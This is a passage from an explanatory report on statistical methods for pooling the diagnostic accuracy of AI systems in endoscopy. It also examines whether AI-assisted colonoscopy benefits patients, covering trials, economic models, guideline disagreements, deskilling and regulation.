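3. It assumes that the true values also differ between studies. These values follow a bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions, with an average and a variance for each measure and a correlation between the two. The correlation is often negative, because studies use different thresholds.
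4. It estimates these five quantities together and converts the two averages back to percentages. The resulting pair is called the summary point.

The hierarchical ROC model describes each study by its accuracy, a, and its threshold, t. In its simplest form,

log odds of sensitivity = t + a/2

log odds of (1 − specificity) = t − a/2.

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that a is the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio. The two studies in the example have similar accuracies (3.35 and 3.79) but very different thresholds (1.27 and −1.05). The model lets both accuracy and threshold vary between studies. Holding accuracy at its average and moving the threshold traces a summary ROC curve, and a further parameter allows this curve to be asymmetric.

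The two models are mathematically equivalent when they include no additional study characteristics. In a review, a summary point makes sense if the studies used similar thresholds, and a curve is more informative if they didn't.

Neither model can correct for poor data, and modelling sensitivity and specificity jointly may barely change the averages. Lv and colleagues obtained 89.9% sensitivity and 90.4% specificity by pooling the measures separately, and 89.8% and 90.5% with the bivariate model.

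### Confidence regions and prediction regions

Reviewers can draw two ellipses around the summary point on an ROC plot. The confidence region shows the uncertainty about the average sensitivity and specificity. The prediction region shows where the true values in a new, similar study would probably lie, and it is larger because it also accounts for differences between studies. With enough studies, the confidence region shrinks almost to a point, but the prediction region stays at least as wide as the spread of true values across studies.

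A hospital needs the prediction region to judge how a system might perform there. In the review by Lv and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for average specificity ran from 86% to 94%, but the prediction region extended from 70% to 100%.

The gap between the interval for average sensitivity and the range expected in a new study is even wider in the review by Liu and colleagues. For the 15 studies with internal validation, where the test images came from the same source as the training images, average sensitivity was 91%, with an interval from 82% to 95%. The variance between studies was 1.89 on the log-odds scale. A rough calculation from these figures puts the sensitivity in a new study anywhere from about 32% to more than 99%.

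### Measuring and explaining differences between studies

Reviews usually describe heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond chance, with the statistic I². It equals (Q − df) / Q, where Q measures the observed spread and df, the number of studies minus one, is the spread expected from chance. Curlej and Soldera (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in predicting colorectal polyp histology*, compared AI with doctors in seven studies and found a Q of 23.35, so I² is (23.35 − 6) / 23.35, or 74%. About three-quarters of the observed spread therefore reflects real differences between the studies. I² doesn't show how large those differences are, because even small ones produce a high I² when the studies are very large.

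A prediction interval shows how much results vary between settings. On average, AI made 1.13 times as many correct diagnoses as the doctors, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.20. The published variance implies a prediction interval from about 0.94 to 1.36, so AI might do slightly worse than doctors in some settings.

To explain why results differ between studies, reviewers often use meta-regression, which tests whether the results vary with some feature of the studies. This can be very misleading when there are few studies. Liu and colleagues found much higher sensitivity in systems trained on "large-scale public datasets" (99% against 87%), and suggest that the size of the training set is a key factor. But the public group had only two studies, and one of them used a public collection of just 1,000 images alongside private data. A study in the "small-scale" group had more than 1.1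 million training images. Both public-data studies also tested their systems by repeatedly splitting a single collection, which could have raised their scores.

The same review found that sensitivity fell from 91% in internal validation to 82% in external validation, and specificity from 93% to 83%. The internal figures come from 15 studies, but the external ones come from only four. Averaging the log odds for those four systems alone gives a smaller fall, from 84% to 81% in sensitivity and from 88% to 83% in specificity. Most of the apparent fall in sensitivity, and about half of the fall in specificity, therefore comes from comparing different studies.

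Individual systems can still lose a lot of accuracy in external testing. In the review by Long and colleagues, one model's sensitivity fell from 83% in internal testing to 53% in external testing.

### Missing studies and repeated data

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Reviewers often check for it by using Deeks' test to see whether smaller studies report higher diagnostic odds ratios. If they do, small studies with poor results may be missing, or the published small studies may have used easier cases.

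The test has little power when studies are few or differ widely, and whether its result counts as significant bias depends on the cut-off. Bai and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.05 and reported no significant bias at P = 0.053. Curlej and Soldera used 0.10, which would have made the same result significant.

Bai and colleagues treated 24 datasets from 15 studies as independent, though several studies contributed more than one dataset, and these may overlap. As a sensible check, they also reran the analysis with each study's datasets merged.

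Two reviews can also appear to confirm each other because they contain the same studies. The reviews by Liu and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues reached similar averages for early gastric cancer, but they share at least four studies, which supply more than half of the images in each review. The reviews also sometimes give different figures for the same study. For Cho's study, Lv and colleagues list 46 cancers among 172 cases, while Liu and colleagues list 165 among 812 images in the internal set alone.

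### The 2026 polyp review

Curlej and Soldera's abstract describes nine studies with 4,752 polyps, in which AI was right on 93% and experts on 82%. The counts in their table add up to only 1,961 lesions for AI and 1,118 for doctors. Many of the comparisons are also not between AI and experts diagnosing polyps.

| Study | AI correct | Humans correct | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudo | 188 of 194 | 161 of 194 | AI and doctors |
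| Sato | 214 of 217 | 177 of 217 | AI and doctors |
| Van der Zander | 92 of 100 | 84 of 100 | AI and doctors |
| Renner | 48 of 52 | 44 of 52 | AI and doctors |
| Djinbachian | 48 of 52 | 44 of 52 | Counts identical to Renner's |
| Barua | 325 of 359 | 317 of 359 | Doctors with and without AI |
| Wang | 124 of 144 | 96 of 144 | Detection with and without AI |
| Chino | 542 of 556 | Not reported | Detection by AI |
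| Mori | 263 of 287 | Not reported | AI alone |

Curlej and Soldera's pooled analysis uses Renner's counts twice, once for Renner and once for Djinbachian. The Djinbachian entry should use the Montreal trial, in which the AI alone classified about 77% of polyps correctly, as Curlej and Soldera report in their discussion. Wang's figure for AI, 86.1%, is 100% minus the 13.9% adenoma miss rate in the tandem trial described earlier, so it measures how many adenomas doctors found rather than how many they classified correctly.

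In the top four rows, the lesion counts are the same for AI and doctors, which suggests that they judged the same cases. Pooling only these studies gives a ratio of about 1.16, slightly higher than the published 1.13, so the errors didn't create the AI's lead. But that estimate is based on 563 lesions, and about three-quarters of its weight comes from Kudo and Sato, whose systems used magnified images. The human figure for Sato is also doubtful, because Curlej and Soldera describe that AI as comparable to experts, which doesn't fit a result of 98.6% for the AI and 81.6% for the doctors. The lower figure may belong to non-experts.

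Where a study had two experts, the pooled analysis included only the first, who was the more accurate in every such study, and this favoured the doctors. The analysis also treated readings of the same lesions as if they came from separate groups, which makes the confidence interval unreliable.

Because the review pooled accuracy, it can't show whether AI and doctors had a similar balance between sensitivity and specificity. Its pooled figure of 93% is well above the roughly 80% accuracy that GI Genius achieved in the live studies from Como, Singapore and Denmark. The review supports the claim that some systems have outperformed some doctors on magnified images, but not that AI in general outperforms experts during colonoscopy.

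### The 2026 early gastric cancer review

Liu and colleagues concluded that AI is about as accurate as expert endoscopists. Their best-known figures, 91% sensitivity and 93% specificity, come from all 15 studies, most of which had no human readers. The comparison with experts is based on five studies that tested AI and endoscopists on the same test set.

This is a much better basis for comparison, but the result is too imprecise to show that the AI and the experts perform equally well. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 2.21, with the wide interval described earlier. The odds ratio for specificity was 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.97. So if experts had a specificity of 90%, the AI's could be between 66% and 95%.

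The AI systems also had higher estimated sensitivity than the experts but lower estimated specificity, which would happen if they called cancer more readily. Liu and colleagues pooled the two odds ratios separately, so their analysis can't test this. A bivariate model of each study's AI and expert results could, though five studies would give a rough answer at best.

### The 2025 umbrella review

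An umbrella review gathers existing meta-analyses. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of AI-assisted endoscopy diagnosis of digestive system tumors*, started with 23 meta-analyses and rated them all as low or very low in quality. They then went back to the original papers, removed duplicates, added newer studies and ran a new pooled analysis of 193 articles, which removes much of the overlap between reviews.

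They then split the results by type of image and study design. AI generally did better on still images than on video for cancers of the oesophagus and bowel, and performed similarly on both for gastric cancer. This fits the concern that stills are too easy, but the still-image and video studies also involved different lesions and AI systems. The preprint described earlier tested the same AI on stills and edited clips of the same cases, and found similar accuracy on both.

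For bowel cancer, retrospective studies had higher sensitivity and prospective ones had higher specificity. Huang, Song and colleagues suspect that researchers working from archives chose images of cleaner bowels. A difference in thresholds would also produce this pattern. Bai and colleagues made the same comparison for precancerous lesions of the oesophagus and stomach, and found that sensitivity was 87% in prospective datasets and 95% in retrospective ones (P = 0.09), with almost no difference in specificity.

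The umbrella review's claim that AI outperforms experts for most tumours has the weakest support. The researchers pooled the AI results and the expert results separately, and many of the studies did not test experts. Suppose three studies with easy cases test only AI, which scores 95% in each, and a fourth study with hard cases tests both AI and experts, who all score 80%. AI then averages 91% and experts average 80%, even though they scored the same on the only cases where both were tested.

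Ratings of the quality of the evidence also vary. Huang, Song and colleagues used GRADE, a standard method, to rate the evidence and found it to be high quality for many outcomes. In a 2024 umbrella review, Zha and colleagues applied GRADE to literature from almost the same period and rated the evidence for most outcomes as low or very low quality.

### What the checklists ask for

Researchers designing or writing up a study can use *QUAIDE* or STARD-AI. Of *QUAIDE*'s 18 recommendations, six cover how researchers collect and label data, four cover the experimental set-up and the algorithm, three cover the reporting of outcomes, and five cover the presentation and interpretation of results.

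STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies of AI in all areas of medicine. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 new or modified items that build on a general checklist from 2015. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline, lists 14 of them as new and four as revised.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, in a copy completed by another research team, requires authors to state the threshold and whether they set it in advance, explain how they handled uncertain results, and give a table of AI results against the reference standard, with confidence intervals. These requirements all date from 2015. The new requirements include stating whether the share and mix of disease in the study match those in the intended patients,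 and how any external test data differ from the training data.

QUADAS-AI, by contrast, is meant to help reviewers judge whether an AI study is biased, and it sets no requirements yet. *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (Ashrafian, 2024) set out a plan to draft questions, have an international panel vote on them and finish by the end of 2024. No final version seems to have appeared.

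Reviewers can meanwhile use QUADAS-3, which came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first describe the ideal study for their question, then judge the risk of bias from the participants, the index test (here the AI), the target condition and the analysis. *Quadas-3* (2026) also has reviewers judge each estimate, where they previously judged the whole study. This suits a paper like Tamura and colleagues', in which the figure for all readings is more trustworthy than the figure for confident readings alone.

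Most of the reviews above used the older QUADAS-2, which wasn't designed for comparing tests, as *Quadas-c* points out. The QUADAS-C extension adds questions about the comparison. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, it covers comparisons of AI with clinicians and of aided with unaided reading, and the questions include whether patients received both tests or were randomly assigned to one.

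Tools for assessing study quality do not replace careful reading. Using QUADAS-2, Lv and colleagues rated the AI testing in Cho's study at high risk of bias, while Liu and colleagues rated it at low risk. The only concern Curlej and Soldera noted about the Djinbachian trial, which had 467 patients, was its small sample.

### A table that keeps the results together

A review can avoid misleading ranges by giving each test set its own row, with sensitivity and specificity side by side. The example below uses five external test sets from Long and colleagues' review. All the systems analyzed white-light images, and pathologists examined the removed tissue in every study. The confidence intervals come from the counts.

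| Study and setting | Definition of invasion | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2024, two centres, Korea | 500 µm threshold | 41 of 77, 53% (42% to 64%) | 133 of 165, 81% (74% to 86%) |
| Goto, 2022, two centres, Japan | 500 µm threshold | 74 of 100, 74% (65% to 82%) | 71 of 100, 71% (61% to 79%) |
| Nam, 2022, two centres, Korea | Any growth into the submucosa | 58 of 80, 73% (62% to 81%) | 71 of 75, 95% (87% to 98%) |
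| Bang, 2021, three centres, Korea, first set | Any growth into the submucosa | 71 of 80, 89% (80% to 94%) | 113 of 126, 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Bang, 2021, second set | Any growth into the submucosa | 173 of 253, 68% (62% to 74%) | 1,125 of 1,344, 84% (82% to 86%) |

The pooled estimate in that review, 75% sensitivity and 84% specificity, does not show that Bang's system did much better on one set than on the other. The table also shows that invasive cancers made up 39% of the first set and 16% of the second, so the mix of cases may have differed in other ways.

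A complete table would also give the threshold and whether the team set it in advance, the unit of analysis, and the number of cases excluded as uncertain. If doctors read the same cases as the AI system, their sensitivity and specificity belong in the same row as the system's. If they read different cases, their results should go in a separate table.

Counts also let readers catch mistakes. Long and colleagues list nine invasive cancers but 39 true positives for another external test set, from Chen and colleagues. Either the case numbers or the results are swapped, so the published sensitivity of 82.9% may be the specificity.

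## Linking diagnostic accuracy to patient benefit

A correct AI output helps a patient only through what the doctor does next. The doctor has to see the output, accept it, and do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as removing a polyp. That action has to change the course of the disease, and the benefit has to outweigh the harm and cost of everything else the AI led doctors to do. Reader studies measure the first steps in this process, and most live trials measure nothing beyond what the doctor found. Polyp detection in colonoscopy is the best-studied case, and even there the last steps depend on assumptions.

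### Following a gain in detection to the end

Suppose 10,000 people have a colonoscopy and have 10,000 adenomas between them. Without AI, doctors find 7,000. The table shows what happens to the other 3,000 when the doctors use AI. All the percentages are invented, and each applies only to the adenomas left after the row above.

| Step | Assumed share | Adenomas left |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the doctor alone | | 3,000 |
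| The camera shows the adenoma and the AI marks it | 80% | 2,400 |
| The doctor notices the mark and agrees | 70% | 1,680 |
| The doctor removes all of it | 95% | 1,596 |
| It would have become a cancer | 1% | 16 |
| No later colonoscopy would have caught it in time | 50% | 8 |
| The cancer would have been fatal | 30% | 2.4 |

With the AI, doctors remove 86% of the adenomas instead of 70%, but this prevents only about eight cancers and two or three deaths among 10,000 people. A perfect AI that marked all 3,000 missed adenomas would prevent ten cancers instead of eight. The assumption that 1% of the extra adenomas would have become cancers affects the result far more, and it doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If the share were only 0.1%, the AI would prevent less than one cancer for about 1,600 extra removals.

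The 70% figure for agreement may be too high or too low. In the German Barrett's trial, doctors who were wrong at first accepted the AI's correct answer only 36% of the time, but a box around a polyp is easier to check than a diagnosis.

### What the trials found, by size of polyp

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025), from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), gives pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Advanced neoplasia here means at least one advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion, the kinds most likely to turn into cancer.

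| Share of patients with at least one | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma (the ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Advanced neoplasia | 11.5% | 12.7% | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Non-neoplastic polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) |

With AI, doctors find an adenoma in eight more of every 100 patients, a harmless polyp in about five more, and advanced neoplasia in about one more. The gain in advanced neoplasia is the least certain of the three. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, analysed each product separately and found no significant gain in advanced adenomas for any of the four with data. Splitting the trials by product leaves fewer patients in each analysis, so this doesn't rule out a small gain. In the 1,373-patient trial in *Late‐breaking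 trials in IBD*, doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients with AI and 7.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) is a network meta-analysis of 13 trials that separates results by polyp size. It compares several AI products indirectly, through the ordinary colonoscopy that every trial used as its control. It pools the number of polyps found per patient, but not the ADR or advanced adenomas. The results are standardised mean differences, which are the difference in average count divided by the standard deviation between patients.

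| Polyp size | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.35) | Very low |
| 6 to 9 mm | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | Low |
| 10 mm or more | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | Low |

If the number of tiny polyps per patient has a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations means about three extra tiny polyps for every ten patients. For large polyps, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.4, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations means one extra polyp for every 250 patients.

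The paper has several errors, but they don't overturn this pattern. Its abstract gives 4,156 participants, but the trials in its table add up to about 9,500. It ranks "Wision AI" and EndoScreener as separate systems, although Wision AI makes EndoScreener. For tiny polyps, it gives a prediction interval from −1.12 to 1.54. The published variance between trials implies roughly −0.2 to 0.65, which still includes zero, or no benefit, but makes a large drop in detection look much less likely. Some authors work for the maker of one of the systems, but leaving out that system's trial barely changed the results.

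The same paper cites a larger meta-analysis by Makar and colleagues, which covered 28 trials and 23,861 participants. There too, the gain came mainly from tiny lesions, and detection of advanced adenomas did not increase significantly.

### ADR as a substitute for cancer

Trials use the adenoma detection rate (ADR) as a surrogate for bowel cancer incidence, which takes years to measure. They do so because patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. This association comes from observational comparisons between doctors, and it may not hold when software raises the rate.

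NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use. In its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), clinical experts objected that the association between ADR and cancer risk dates from before AI, when doctors probably raised their ADR through better technique. A doctor who cleans the bowel well and looks behind every fold sees more of the lining, and so finds more lesions of every kind, including large flat ones. AI can only mark what the camera already shows. If two doctors both have an ADR of 45%, one through careful technique and the other through software, their patients may therefore have different risks of cancer.

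The size of the extra polyps also matters. One of NICE's experts said that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer. Those that do usually take many years, so a later colonoscopy has a good chance of finding them. Finding and removing the others is overdiagnosis, because they would never have harmed the patient. Nobody can tell in advance which tiny polyps will become cancer, so detecting more of them leads to both more prevention and more overdiagnosis.

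Downes and colleagues counter that small adenomas are worth finding because some grow into advanced ones. That is true, but it supports only a small, delayed benefit per polyp.

The added burden of AI-assisted detection is immediate. Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas (2026), in *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, cite a 39% increase in removals of non-neoplastic polyps from the meta-analysis by Makar and colleagues. Each removal takes time, carries a small risk of bleeding, and usually produces a sample for laboratory testing. Finding extra adenomas can also move a patient into surveillance, which means repeat colonoscopies at shorter intervals. How many patients this affects depends on local rules. Where doctors don't call people back early for one or two small adenomas, finding more of them adds much less surveillance.

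### Models in place of trials

No randomised trial has yet shown whether AI-assisted colonoscopy changes the number of people who develop bowel cancer or die from it. Downes and colleagues, who searched up to June 2025, found no data on either outcome. This is because such a trial would have to be very large. By a rough calculation, if AI cut the ten-year risk of cancer from 0.82% to 0.71%, a trial would need nearly 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in deaths from 15 to 13 per 10,000 would take more than half a million in each group.

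Those risks come from the simulation the guideline panels used. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, modelled cohorts of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. They assumed everybody attended screening and surveillance. They took the effect of AI on the ADR from trials, and the effect of the ADR on cancer from an observational study of doctors.

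| Over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer, colonoscopy as the screening test | 0.82% | 0.71% | −0.11 points (−0.43 to 0.21) |
| Surveillance colonoscopy, same group | 26.45% | 32.82% | 6.37 points (5.8 to 6.9) |
| Bowel cancer, screening with a stool test first | 5.82% | 5.77% | −0.05 points (−0.33 to 0.15) |
| Surveillance colonoscopy, same group | 52.26% | 53.08% | 0.82 points (0.38 to 1.26) |

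When colonoscopy is the screening test, about 57 more people enter surveillance for each cancer prevented. The increase in surveillance is fairly certain, but the interval for the reduction in cancer includes zero.

The model can't test whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer, because it assumes that a rise in the ADR from AI lowers cancer risk as much as the same difference in ADR between doctors. If NICE's experts are right, the true benefit is smaller than the model estimates. The ten-year limit biases the estimate downward, since many small adenomas would take longer than that to become cancers.

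Models that follow patients for a lifetime predict larger benefits. A US model by Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2023) assumed that AI raises the average ADR from 26% to 37%. According to Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, it predicted 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 people, about seven times as many cancers prevented as in the ten-year model. The gap is due partly to the longer horizon and partly to the larger assumed ADR gain, which was 11 percentage points compared with eight in the pooled trials.

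Direct evidence on patient benefit is coming slowly. A draft NICE plan for gathering evidence lists one study of cancer rates after colonoscopy with Olympus's ENDO-AID system. It also describes FORE AI, which will run another system, CADDIE, on recorded colonoscopies and follow the patients for three years. These patients come from a trial that randomised them to colonoscopy with or without dye sprayed on the bowel lining. Because they were not randomised to AI, FORE AI may show which AI-marked polyps are associated with later cancer, but not whether using AI prevents it.

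### Three panels, three recommendations

In 2025, three guideline panels reached different conclusions from largely the same evidence. The BMJ Rapid Recommendations panel published *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) published *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. According to The Hospitalist (2025), the AGA and the BMJ's partners had collaborated on the evidence review. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) panel worked from the BMJ panel's evidence tables.

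| Panel | Recommendation | How it weighed benefit and burden |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ | Weak, against routine use | Burdens likely for many patients, benefits small and very uncertain |
| AGA | None either way | A close trade-off, with very low certainty about cancer and deaths |
| ESGE | Weak, in favour, for screening and surveillance only | A chance of avoiding cancer counts for more than extra colonoscopies |

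The evidence can't explain the split. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA's work, is also an author of the BMJ guideline. In absolute terms, the ESGE and BMJ panels both had an estimate of 11 fewer cancers, two fewer deaths and about 635 more people in surveillance per 10,000. (One passage of the ESGE statement reverses the numbers of deaths, but its table has them the right way round.)

The panels disagreed about what patients would want. Both considered an individual patient who has agreed to a colonoscopy, but the BMJ panel thought most would not accept the extra burden for such an uncertain gain, while the ESGE panel thought most would. According to the ESGE, the BMJ panel had found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about CADe, so both panels were guessing. The AGA had surveys of patients and providers, according to Patient Care's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy*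 (2025), but still made no recommendation.

The panels' make-up may also have mattered. The BMJ panel had three patients, 11 healthcare providers and seven methodologists. The ESGE chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy who knew CADe from practice or research, though it gave no vote to anyone with a financial interest in the products. The ESGE panel voted 13 to 6, so four switched votes from the majority would have reversed the result.

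The recommendations also differ less than they appear to. A weak recommendation means patients and doctors can reasonably choose either way. The BMJ panel accepts individual decisions where a hospital already has the software, and the AGA does not oblige clinicians to use it but encourages them to start as the systems improve. Surveying several hundred patients on which option they would choose, given the estimates per 10,000, would do more to settle the disagreement than another trial measuring the ADR.

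### Cost

Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas list seven economic models of AI in colonoscopy. In most of them, AI saved money or cost little for the benefit it brought.

The estimated benefits are tiny. In a Japanese model, AI raised the average from 20.4088 to 20.4098 QALYs per person, a gain of about nine hours of healthy life. At that gain, AI was cost-effective only at about 6,000 yen or less per examination. The limit in the US lifetime model is higher, at $579 per colonoscopy, because the assumed effect on cancer is much larger.

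In a Spanish model, CADx saved about €208 per patient, on the assumption that doctors would use it to leave some tiny polyps in place and discard others without sending them to a pathologist. This strategy would avoid 173 polyp removals and 370 laboratory examinations per 1,000 patients. In the live studies described earlier, however, CADx was often not accurate enough for this strategy, and NICE allows the use of CADx only in research.

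Using its own model, NICE estimated that every system whose cost it could estimate was good value, and that all but one were both cheaper and more effective than ordinary colonoscopy. Yet the probability that any given system was good value was only about 50% at NICE's usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The model used the ADR as a stand-in for sensitivity, assumed that patients' later colonoscopies would not use AI, and left out the surveillance that follows when doctors find several small polyps. Some committee members thought minor changes to the assumptions could reverse the result.

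### Loss of skill

If doctors come to depend on AI, they may find fewer adenomas when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

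That is nearly as large as the eight-point gain from AI in the pooled trials, but the study can't show that AI caused it. No comparison group of doctors worked without AI over the same months, so a change in patients or workload could have lowered the rate. The ADR in examinations that used AI was only about 25%, also below the rate before AI was introduced, which suggests such a change. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower both rates, while a loss of skill among doctors wouldn't easily explain the low rate with AI unless AI made up for only part of that loss.

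A British study, NAIAD, measured the ADR before, during and after the use of an AI system in hospitals. NICE's committee considered it alongside reports from other countries of a lower ADR once AI was removed, but decided that it couldn't draw strong conclusions because the studies weren't designed to test whether using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and compare the changes in their unaided performance. It would also need to follow them for some months after the AI is switched off, because a drop that disappears within a few weeks matters much less than a lasting one.

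Even a real loss of skill could harm patients only in some situations, such as when the software is unavailable, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, or when the AI misses a lesion that the doctor would once have noticed. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all, which a study of experienced doctors can't measure.

### What regulators require

In 2021 the FDA authorised GI Genius and created a category for software that detects lesions during endoscopy. A manufacturer must show in clinical testing that the device detects lesions as intended, and evaluate all adverse events. It must also test the algorithm on its own, measure whether the device degrades the picture or delays the video, and show that the intended users can operate it safely and correctly. The label must summarise the clinical testing. Manufacturers of later products can obtain clearance by showing that their product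 is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

None of these rules requires evidence about cancer, deaths or surveillance. That is reasonable for a device that only marks areas on the screen, but clearance therefore covers only the first part of the chain from accuracy to patient benefit and leaves the rest to doctors, health services and guideline panels. The intended use is similarly narrow. A document NICE prepared for its assessment quotes one product's statement that the device is an adjunct and that users should not rely on it alone.

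Similarly, a European CE mark allows a system to be sold but does not prove that it improves detection. Pentax's Discovery has the mark, but the trials that NICE reviewed did not show a significant increase in the ADR, so NICE restricted it to research. The trial results may only reflect a shortage of data, since Discovery had fewer and smaller trials than most of its competitors.

### Adopting now or waiting

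The case for adoption begins with missed adenomas, which are common and which AI reduces. In the evidence tables behind the ESGE's recommendation, the adenoma miss rate fell from 35% to 16% with AI. The examination takes only a minute or two longer, and the ten-year model predicts no increase in bleeding or perforation. A trial that counts cancers could take more than a decade, by which time the software tested would be obsolete. If the model is right, using AI would prevent about 1,100 cancers over ten years for every million screening colonoscopies.

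The same model also supports waiting, because every million colonoscopies with AI would put about 64,000 more people into surveillance, whether or not any cancers were prevented. Where colonoscopy appointments are scarce, those people compete with patients who have symptoms and a higher chance of cancer. Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* quotes Benjamin Lebwohl, an author of the AGA guideline, as confident that AI will lead to more polyp removals and more colonoscopies but less sure how far it will reduce cancer. Early adoption also makes it harder to measure that reduction later, because few hospitals will be left to serve as controls.

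In March 2026, NICE decided that hospitals in England can use six of the systems for detection for four years, on condition that the companies gather evidence on the type and size of adenomas found, later cancers and changes in patients' care. This is better than unconditional adoption, but four years is a short time for a small adenoma to become a cancer. The draft plan also proposed comparing patients with earlier patients who had colonoscopy without AI, but cancer rates can change over time for many other reasons. The final version, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, prefers randomised trials for comparing treatments.

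A health service that can't give every hospital AI software at once could decide the order by lottery and then follow all the patients through cancer registries. The average wait for the software would be no longer, and hospitals still waiting would serve as the comparison group. The large US veterans' study allocated its devices at random, so its records could give an early estimate of the effect on cancer, provided the control hospitals don't adopt AI too soon.
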